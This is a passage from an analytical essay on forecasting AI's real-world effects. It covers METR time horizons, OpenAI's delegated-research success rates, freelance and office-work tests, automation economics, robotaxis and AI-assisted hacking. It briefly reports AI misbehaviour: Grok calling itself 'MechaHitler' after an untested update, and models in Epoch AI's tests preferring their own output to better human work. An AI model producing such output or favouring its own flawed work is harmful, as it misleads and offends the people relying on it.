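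Some biases could make models look less capable than they are. METR deliberately picks tasks that current models fail, which could make its suite harder than ordinary work of the same length. Length may also be a poor guide to difficulty in some kinds of work. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of success. Price should roughly follow an engineer's hours, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why there is no correlation.

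### What a higher success rate costs

tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's original horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. The table applies METR's curve to a model with a 40-hour horizon. The middle column uses the typical slope, which makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% one. The last column uses the shallower slope implied by Claude Opus 4.6's results, which makes the 80% horizon a tenth of the 50% one.

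| Required success rate | Typical slope | Shallow slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 90% | 3.1 hours | 1 hour |
| 95% | 78 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 11 minutes | 1 minute |

The bottom rows are calculated because METR can't measure a 99% horizon. They still show that someone who needs 99% reliability gets only minutes of usable work from a "40-hour" model, and can't tell whether that is one minute or eleven.

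The rate a buyer needs depends mainly on how cheaply somebody can catch a failure. Take a three-hour task that a person can check in half an hour and must redo completely if the model got it wrong. At 46% success, the expected human time is

0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours

which saves nearly an hour. Using the model pays whenever its success rate is above 0.5 / 3, or 17%. This assumes that the checker catches every failure and that failures do no damage in the meantime. Neither holds for a model that sends payments or answers patients.

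The software company wanted agents to succeed 80% of the time, with less than a day of checking. By the same calculation, an 80-hour ticket that takes eight hours to check would be worth handing over at any success rate above 10%. So the company could start using agents on these tickets long before it could safely leave ten junior posts empty. It needs the 80% standard for the hiring decision because somebody has to be there to redo the failed tickets.

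### Thirty-three times too long

In November 2026 Naam compared horizons from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google report about AI in their own research. He converted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into a METR-style horizon at 80% success, then divided it by the company's internal figure for the same success rate. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios for the original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, were even higher, at 111 and 114.

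Those two comparisons match the models. Naam also used the best ECI score available on 1 September, which converts to 26.7 hours, and got ratios of 133 and 177. Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. If he used the same internal figures for the ratios of 33 and 41, the matched models had converted horizons of a little over six hours. His headline number could have changed by a factor of four depending on which benchmark figure he used as the numerator.

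OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November post subtitled "The jagged frontier", estimates how often agents finished a delegated research task without anyone stepping in. It groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results.

| Length of task for a person | Success in March | Success in October |
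|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A rough check on Naam needs only these four numbers, METR's curve, and the geometric midpoint of each group (2.83 and 5.66 hours).

1. In October the log-odds of success were −0.160 for the shorter tasks and −0.619 for the longer ones. Tasks twice as long lowered them by 0.459, so the slope is 0.459 / ln 2 = 0.66.
2. The curve crosses 50% at 2.83 × e^(−0.160/0.66), or about 2.2 hours.
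3. The 80% horizon is 2.2 hours × (1/4)^(1/0.66), or about 16 minutes.

That is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio. The same steps give a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes for March. The 50% horizon therefore grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every 153 days, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Naam also finds that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend.

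The slow growth in the 80% horizon is the least reliable figure here, because it comes from extending a curve from tasks of two hours or more down to a quarter of an hour. If October's 35% had been 33%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would barely have changed.

The mix of tasks also changed between March and October. OpenAI's researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate, which would exaggerate the models' progress, or they may have started delegating harder ones, which would hide some of that progress.

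An average over delegated tasks also combines very different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents passed 79% of their checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). A company whose tickets resemble those coding tasks should expect much less than 46%.

In September, before these figures came out, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), another post with the same main title, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern". It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Extending the October curve to a three-day task gives a success rate of about 17%. Both posts can be accurate, because the September definition doesn't specify a success rate.

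*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for one of its newest models, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", which is a broader finding than the 9 minutes. It adds that some components of the work are being automated, but humans remain involved.

### Three replies to Naam

Critics have replied that ECI may be the wrong measure to convert, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies, and that some of the internal tasks were impossible.

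The conversion does seem to give horizons that are too long at the top end. A horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success normally corresponds to one of about 133 hours at 50%, and METR's November figure for the best models is reportedly about a work week, or 40 hours. But using METR's figure instead doesn't resolve the benchmark's disagreement with OpenAI's 12 minutes. Forty hours at 50% means about eight hours at 80%, which is still 40 times as long.

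ECI also combines different skills into one score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, so the overall score overstates its software skill by two points. The index has been rising 14 points a year, which makes two points about seven weeks of progress. That is enough to lengthen a horizon by a factor of 1.4, but too little to explain a factor of 33.

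Anthropic is probably ahead on practical work. Lee puts its Claude Fable 5.1 at 167 in software, three points above GPT-6 Astra, which is a lead of about eleven weeks at the usual pace. But Anthropic would need a lead of 18 months to offset a 33-fold gap at one doubling every 110 days, and nine months even at twice that pace.

Anthropic's own measurements can't settle this. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "led" work when it completed most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision, and the ratings come partly from Claude. METR found fast progress at Anthropic on clearly specified tasks, which is where benchmark results and real work can differ. Naam fairly complains that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. Until Anthropic publishes figures like OpenAI's,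 nobody outside the company can test this reply properly.

The objection that some tasks are impossible is stronger than it first seems. An agent may lack permission to use a machine, or the researcher may have asked for a result that doesn't exist. If a fifth of the tasks at every length are impossible, no model can exceed an 80% success rate at any length. The next table repeats the calculation from OpenAI's four numbers after removing the same share of impossible tasks from every group. The shares are assumptions, chosen to show how much they affect the result.

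| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, October | Doubling time at 50% | Doubling time at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes | 153 days | 570 days |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes | 133 days | 280 days |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes | 119 days | 180 days |

Even if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, accounting for them would lengthen the 80% horizon less than threefold, so most of the gap would remain. But the same assumption would change the growth rate considerably. OpenAI's 50% horizon would double every 119 days, nearly as fast as METR's reported 110, and the 80% horizon, which otherwise barely grows, would double every six months.

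Naam is therefore right that the benchmark hours badly overstate what these agents do unaided in a real laboratory, but the evidence that this gap is widening is much weaker. Newsroom America notes that people also disagree about how to interpret the gap. One fairly mild interpretation is that it reflects a difference in tasks, since OpenAI itself calls those in METR's original suite easier and more verifiable than the ones its employees assign. Some of the 33-fold gap may also be easy to close, given that Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly flat stretch in the difficulty of short tasks.

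OpenAI's researchers rely on agents despite the low horizons. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. These figures show what the researchers believe and how much computing they use, which is weaker evidence than finished work. But the figures make sense if checking the agents' work takes little effort, as in the three-hour example.

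### Tests of judgement

Some research work has no answer that a computer can check. For its November update, METR added tasks of this kind that matter for automating AI research.

In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, yet METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar". Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be worth building.

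Models did worse than people at the other task, scoring philosophical arguments. This task is closer to refereeing than to research. Scientists do something similar when they decide which of two explanations to believe. Whoever sets the standard for such a test also has to rely on human judgement.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the move to more creative tests. He told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work, and that a fuller understanding would take many more tests.

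METR had already seen a similar split within one model. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. When METR (2026) assessed the next version in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and added a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task that ends in a written report and a benchmark of conceptual argument.

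OpenAI's researchers made much the same complaint in interviews, criticizing the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they sampled from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. An anecdote about two successive models is too little evidence to establish a trend, but it is a reason not to treat judgement as a fixed limit.

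### Paid jobs and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects that somebody paid for. Human judges, rather than an automatic scorer, decide whether a client would find the AI's result at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

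Here too, the best model falls short on most projects, but the freelance score has risen quickly. Going from 2.5% to 41.3% is a rise of 3.3 in log-odds. On METR's curve with a typical slope, each doubling of the horizon adds about 0.6 to the log-odds on any given task, so thirteen months at one doubling every 110 days would add about 2.1. The freelance score rose faster than that, and even the models at 21% were 2.3 above the starting score of 2.5%.

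This comparison assumes that job length affects success on freelance work the way task length does in METR's suite, which nobody has shown. Developers also start to target an index once it is public. Still, the index is the clearest case of a real-work measure that started far below the benchmarks and has climbed at least as fast.

Epoch AI ran the most direct test by giving models its own employees' work. In an earlier experiment, its senior researcher Anson Ho had tried to automate his job. The models failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. Hong and colleagues extended the test to other work, such as graphic design and planning a research project. The models had to gather their own context and use tools, and Epoch AI judged the results as it would an employee's.

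In October 2026, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models for the November round, and none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, although the two roughly tie on ECI.

A score of 65% here means about two-thirds of the points in a marking scheme, not a 65% success rate. An analysis that has the right data but misses the main finding may earn most of the points and still be no use to the person who asked for it. Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre.

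The 17-point gap matters more to a buyer than the average does. The two models scored equally on the index, but one was much better on Epoch AI's tasks, and no conversion of a single capability score could have revealed that difference.

### Timing people who use AI

How well a model does alone or on tests may not show whether it will save a person time. In 2025, METR ran a randomized controlled trial comparing how long experienced open-source developers took with and without AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that the developers were 19% slower with it. The trial used models from early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour.

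The checking calculation from earlier shows how that can happen, and why a one-hour horizon didn't guarantee even a small benefit. As an invented example, suppose an expert needs 60 minutes for a job and spends 25 minutes writing prompts, waiting and checking. If the model succeeds one time in four, the expected time is 25 + 0.75 × 60 = 70 minutes, which is 17% longer. People who know their code well have little to gain from the model and can lose a lot of time looking for its mistakes.

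In its February 2026 follow-up, METR found that newer models probably do speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to do it without AI. Others now run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task is no longer a good measure of how much AI speeds them up.

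Holding work back in this way makes the measured benefit too small. For example, if AI halves the time for five of ten one-hour jobs and does nothing for the rest, it saves 2.5 hours in 10, or 25%. If developers withhold four of the five jobs that AI helps with, the six jobs left in the trial take five and a half hours instead of six, a saving of 8%. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was larger than the one in its raw data.

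Within about a year, the effect changed from a slowdown to a probable speedup. Anyone who had treated the 19% as a fact about AI in general, rather than about early-2025 models, would have been wrong by the next winter. The size of the current gain is unknown. Kwa says estimating it from a time horizon would require data on how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand.

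### Discount the level and the rate separately

Every real-work measure here shows capability well below what the benchmarks suggest, but the rate of improvement varies between them. The Remote Labor Index rose at least as fast as METR's trend, OpenAI's 50% horizon rose somewhat more slowly, and its 80% horizon may have risen very slowly or not at all.

A projection should treat these as two corrections because they behave differently over time. A gap in the level costs a fixed delay:

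delay = doubling time × log₂(how many times too long the benchmark horizon is)

If capability doubles every 110 days, correcting a fivefold overstatement of its current level delays the projected date by 255 days, and correcting a 33-fold one delays it by 555, however far off the target is. A slower growth rate lengthens the whole wait, including the delay from that correction. The same distinction between level and rate appeared in ErnestScribbler's recalculation of METR's trend.

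The software company needs METR's time horizon to rise tenfold, from 40 hours to 400. The table starts in late November 2026, and the slower pace is OpenAI's 153 days.

| Overstatement at 80% success | Doubling every 110 days | Doubling every 153 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | November 2027 | April 2028 |
| 5-fold | August 2028 | April 2029 |
| 33-fold | May 2029 | May 2030 |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for this company, because OpenAI's figure covers unusually open-ended research and may include tasks that nobody could have done. The top row is almost certainly too optimistic.

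The company can narrow this down by having a current model attempt 30 of its finished tickets that each took about eight hours, with the code restored to its state before each fix. The people who wrote the original fixes should judge the results. If the model's 50% time horizon on the benchmark is 40 hours, METR's curve predicts that it will complete 80% of eight-hour tasks, or 24 of the 30. If it completes only 15, its horizon on the company's work is about eight hours, and the benchmark overstates it about fivefold.

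Thirty tickets give only a rough estimate. With 15 successes, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%, so the overstatement could be from about 2-fold to 12-fold. At 110 days per doubling, that is a delay of four to thirteen months. This range is still narrower than the one between Naam and the benchmarks, and it is based on the relevant code.

Giving the same 30 tickets to the best model available in six months would provide the company's first estimate of the rate. Both models will have done the same tasks, so some of the luck in choosing the tasks will cancel out. The company should keep the tickets private, since a published set could end up in training data. Until it has the second result, mid-2028 to mid-2029 is a more defensible planning range than late 2027, and the company should hire this year's juniors on the assumption that they will have work in 2028.

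## Work out what the capability would change

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it. The study behind these figures estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of work with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a very capable system can change little for years, because companies must first turn it into products and people must then change how they work. They consider AI "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, so they expect large effects, but over decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies to them thesis by thesis. The group expected AI to start improving itself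 within two to ten years and to exceed most estimates of its limits.

### Adoption, reorganisation and liability

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that access spreads much faster than use. The AI Futures Project replies by citing one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor answer, in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that such surveys count trivial uses. The American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but its count included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

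Like a benchmark score, the share of people who use AI has a ceiling, and it doesn't measure how much anyone does with AI. Hours of use are better to project, and on that measure Narayanan and Kapoor were right about 2024.

Their next premise is that the big gains come only after organisations change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely any visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also changed whom they hired and how they trained workers. The OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence* describes similar trouble with AI. Managers can't tell what return they will get, underestimate how much of the firm has to change, and often lack the skills and data.

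The AI Futures Project thinks adopting AI takes much less reorganising than adopting electric motors did, because a lawyer can consult AI as she would a paralegal, without asking her firm. It adds that the boldest adopters determine the pace of change, and that the most important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces. This reply works well for some effects, such as a few bold lawyers changing how they write their own briefs, but poorly for others, such as staff cuts, which those lawyers can't make until their firm reorganises.

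The third premise concerns safety and liability. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals have reason to be careful, because a sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

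The AI Futures Project counters with the example of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. After an untested update in July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", yet millions of people kept asking it questions. This shows that some companies release first and test later. But X didn't have to pay damages to everyone who read a bad answer. Liability slows adoption where the adopter has to pay for errors, as a hospital may have to for a missed case of sepsis.

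The essay also relies on Narayanan's argument that AI can learn only so fast from real use. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while driverless cars took over two decades. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay comes from how much data today's AI needs, and that amount could fall. The comparison is a bit unfair, since a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning to see and move, but it does show that the two decades weren't inevitable. The reply doesn't apply to knowledge that takes time to produce, such as whether a drug is still safe after five years.

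The deepest disagreement is about AI that improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a better design can't remove obstacles outside the AI, such as laws and slow institutions, but they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrives. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which makes self-improvement less remote but isn't evidence that hospitals or courts will move faster. Cotra asked Narayanan whether he would change his mind if he saw AI companies letting their own systems act as team leads, handle procurement and move significant sums of money, and he said he would, substantially.

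### The work that remains

A company that adopts agents eagerly still has to do whatever they can't. Suppose the software company's ten junior programmers spend 60% of their hours on tickets that agents could take over, and 40% on client calls, releases and repairs. If the agents did their part instantly and at no cost, each job would need 40% as much human time, and the same ten people could finish 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as many. More generally, if AI takes over a fraction s of the work, and each unit of output still needs all of the rest,

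largest possible gain = 1 / (1 − s)

Automating half the work at most doubles output, automating 90% raises it at most tenfold, and automating 99% raises it at most a hundredfold. Automating the last tasks therefore raises the maximum output far more than automating the first.

The company expects checking an 80-hour ticket to take eight hours, a tenth of the original time. This adds 0.06 to the human share and lowers the gain to 1/0.46, or about 2.2.

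The effect on jobs then depends on how much work clients order. If they order as much as before, the company needs five juniors instead of ten. If lower prices bring in 2.2 times as many orders, it needs all ten.

The tenfold ceiling assumes that people move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, and that the tasks come in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. Economists relax the second assumption with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is zero, more of one task can't make up for less of another at all.

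The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out the gain when machines do the automated tasks in unlimited quantity and nothing else changes, so that nobody moves. With s as the automated tasks' share of total cost, and σ below 1,

gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

If people did all the work at the start, and everyone displaced moves to the remaining tasks and does them equally well, the amount of remaining work done also rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), so the exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ). The table shows both cases with 90% of the work automated.

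| σ | Nobody moves | Everyone displaced moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | 10× |
| 0.3 | 2.7× | 27× |
| 0.5 | 10× | 100× |
| 0.75 | 1,000× | 10,000× |

In the top left corner, the software company has unlimited code but only as many client calls and releases as before, so it delivers nothing extra. The ceiling on the gain is tenfold when proportions are fixed and people move. The gain also happens to be tenfold at σ = 0.5 when nobody moves. It can be much larger where tasks can replace one another more easily, so anyone who quotes the ceiling should say which case they mean.

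People who keep their jobs can also do the remaining tasks better. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one botched task spoils the whole. Suppose a job has four such tasks, and the quality of each rises with the square root of the time spent on it. If a machine takes over one task and does it as well as the person did, the person has a third more time for each of the others, which multiplies the quality of the result by (4/3)^1.5, or 1.54. The machine would be worth using even if it did its task 20% worse than the person did, because the result would still be 23% better (0.8 × 1.54 = 1.23). A firm that considered only whether AI does each task better than a person would reject that machine.

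### Weak links in a whole economy

Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". The idea goes back to economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Jones's favourite evidence is that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) asks whether anyone told of that improvement in 1970 would have guessed that the American economy would keep growing at about 2% a year.

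Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3 for their main results. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with that value, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Cognitive work that someone could do remotely at a computer is perhaps a third of the economy, and an unlimited free supply of it would raise output by 19% (they report 18%).

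That figure assumes every displaced office worker stays idle. Labour earns about two-thirds of national income. Cognitive work accounts for half of that, and physical and face-to-face work for the other half. If all the office workers moved into physical and face-to-face jobs and did them as well as the people already doing them, the same equation gives a rise of 48%, with buildings and machines unchanged. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes years, so the true figure would start near 19% and climb slowly.

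Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future twice, letting automation speed up research as well as production. If machines improve as fast as they have across private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would be at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

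The historical measurements behind these simulations are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call heroic. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, that lower bound drops to 0.1 percentage points.

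Critics mostly accept the model's arithmetic but dispute the speed of growth it predicts. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that the model spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks, when firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks because the returns are highest there. It also suggests adding digital workers to the model, since slow-growing human labour is the main drag on growth, but concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) used similar mathematics to reach nearly the opposite conclusion to the model's. It argues that if full automation is possible at all, bottlenecks are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the final tasks are worth the most.

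Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes once the last weak links are automated, but they and their critics disagree about when that will happen. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor responds to a fast scenario in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, and expects at least 30% by then because automation will come sooner. For a plan that ends in 2030, the weak links matter on either view, since even the critics think most tasks must be automated before growth takes off.

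### Productivity and jobs so far

Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity, which Erdil criticised for holding AI's abilities fixed, is now a historical benchmark. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) put the gain at no more than 0.66% over ten years, or 0.06% a year, as Acemoglu wrote in Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024). Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel soon questioned his inputs and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much.

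*AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's inputs with Anthropic's January 2026 data on how people use Claude. Both cover a little under a fifth of the national wage bill. Acemoglu took his speedups from randomized experiments in 2022 and 2023, in which an hour's task took about 45 minutes with AI. He also assumed that firms would find only about one in four suitable tasks worth automating. That assumption is unnecessary for the Claude data, which come from conversations in late 2025, because people were already using Claude for the work. In those conversations, an hour's task took about 6 minutes. The resulting estimate is 1.8 percentage points a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after adjustments. Over ten years, 0.7 points a year compounds to 7%, and 1.8 points to 20%.

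The new speedups are almost certainly too high for work as a whole. People bring Claude the tasks it is good at, and a conversation doesn't record what happens afterwards. If Claude cuts an hour's task to 6 minutes but the user spends another 20 minutes checking and fixing the answer, the speedup falls from tenfold to 2.3-fold. Experiments avoid the first problem, but the ones Acemoglu used tested models that are now about four years old. The adjusted range is the better guide, but it estimates what current use could add if it spread, and nobody has yet measured such a rise in national statistics. Acemoglu hasn't been persuaded, and said in April that widespread automation won't happen in the next few years (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*).

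The most extreme figure of 2026 comes from Anthropic's securities filing. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which draws on the filing, reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. METR estimated that the company's overall pace had doubled. The two figures measure different things, and lines of code are a poor measure of value. Still, the formula gives a doubling if writing code had been half of the work and the other half took as long as before.

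Evidence on jobs is older and mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of American workers to compare people of the same age in occupations more and less exposed to AI, allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the others after late 2022. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. It found no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. AI users saved about 3% of their time.

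Both results can be right, because a firm that wants fewer programmers can stop hiring beginners, which would hardly change an average over all workers. The American result may also partly reflect the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom, although the comparison within firms removes part of that effect. Both studies predate agents that can finish a week's work, so neither gives a rate to project to 2028.

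### Driverless cars

Self-driving cars are a long-running example of the gap between a capability and its effects. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. When people promised millions of driverless cars by 2020, test cars could already handle most of an ordinary journey. But a car that can handle 99% of situations still needs a driver for the rest, so the technology improved steadily for years without eliminating the cost of a driver.

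Waymo has since crossed that threshold in several cities. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports more than half a million rides a week in November. The company found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. This is Waymo's own analysis, but luck is an unlikely explanation over that many miles. The distance is still too short to tell whether deaths are also lower, because American drivers average roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and would have had only about three.

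On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways despite their good record. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time in 2026. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). A driverless service has to be safe on average and also behave acceptably in rare situations, and a regulator can stop it for failing at either.

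Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's 270 million miles still equal only about 45 minutes of the nation's driving. If its rides average five miles and their number doubles every year, Waymo would reach a tenth of American driving in a little over eleven years, around the start of 2038. Even if the software never improved again, it would need millions of cars and places to charge and clean them.

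Driverless cars therefore affect different people at very different times. A passenger in San Francisco can already ride without a driver, but a lorry drivers' union has years before robotaxis could threaten a large share of driving jobs, and longer if freeways stay closed to them.

### When a few users are enough

Cotra argued the opposite to Narayanan. He was asking when AI would replace the last job, which depends on the most cautious adopters, while she was asking where the first explosive consequence would appear. She worried most about harmful uses, because regulation and customers' preferences don't restrain them the way they restrain helpful ones.

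Mathematics was the first field to change this way. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours, though a mathematician disputes the credit. In October the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reports that its model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each.

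That is a success rate of about 9%, which would be far too low for a robotaxi. It was enough in mathematics, because a failed attempt hurts nobody and a computer can check many of the proofs. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, with little harm to anyone. No customer had to adopt the model and no institution had to reorganise before the results counted. But an engineer still has to find a use for a theorem before it has effects outside mathematics.

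In cryptography, results from AI models that the public couldn't use quickly led governments to change their advice. On 30 November Anthropic published work by an unreleased model that included a new attack on some of the mathematics behind encryption meant to resist quantum computers. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack doesn't break the American standards, but expected it to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to the new encryption. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that separate, unpublished discoveries led American officials to urge a faster switch that same week.

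Attackers need only cheap models to carry out AI-assisted hacks. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At that pace, October's total would be about 1,600, at least eight times the monthly figure in spring. Many of the breaches reportedly involved AI, but the count doesn't show how many would have happened without it.

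Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the harms, because an attacker has only to break one. If a firm has n systems, and each has an independent chance p of a breach in a given month, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 200 systems has a 0.01% chance of being breached in a given month, the chance that at least one is breached that month is about 2%. If cheap agents let attackers try ten times as hard and each system's chance rises to 0.1%, the overall chance rises almost tenfold, to about 18%. A defender who secures 90% of the systems still leaves 20 open.

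Narayanan thinks this picture leaves out defenders' own automation and the layers of protection that stop one flaw from becoming a disaster. The British agency's findings partly support him. It said the attacks were faster and cheaper rather than new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. But firms face the same delays in adopting good practice as in adopting anything else, and attackers act in the meantime.

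### Date the slowest condition

Turning a projected capability into a projected effect starts with naming the effect precisely enough that somebody could later check it. The software company might write "We handle our present number of tickets with five junior programmers instead of ten" rather than "AI transforms our business," which is too vague to check.

The next step is to list everything else that must be true and date each item separately. The capability date below comes from the earlier comparison with real work. The contract date and the nine months are assumptions that the company could replace with facts from its own files.

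| What must be true | Date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents finish four in five of the company's own two-week tickets | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 | Benchmark trend, corrected for real work |
| Clients allow agents to change their code | January 2029 | Present contracts forbid it until they expire |
| Senior staff can check the work and handle failures | Spring 2029 to spring 2030 | Nine months of reorganisation once the agents are good enough |
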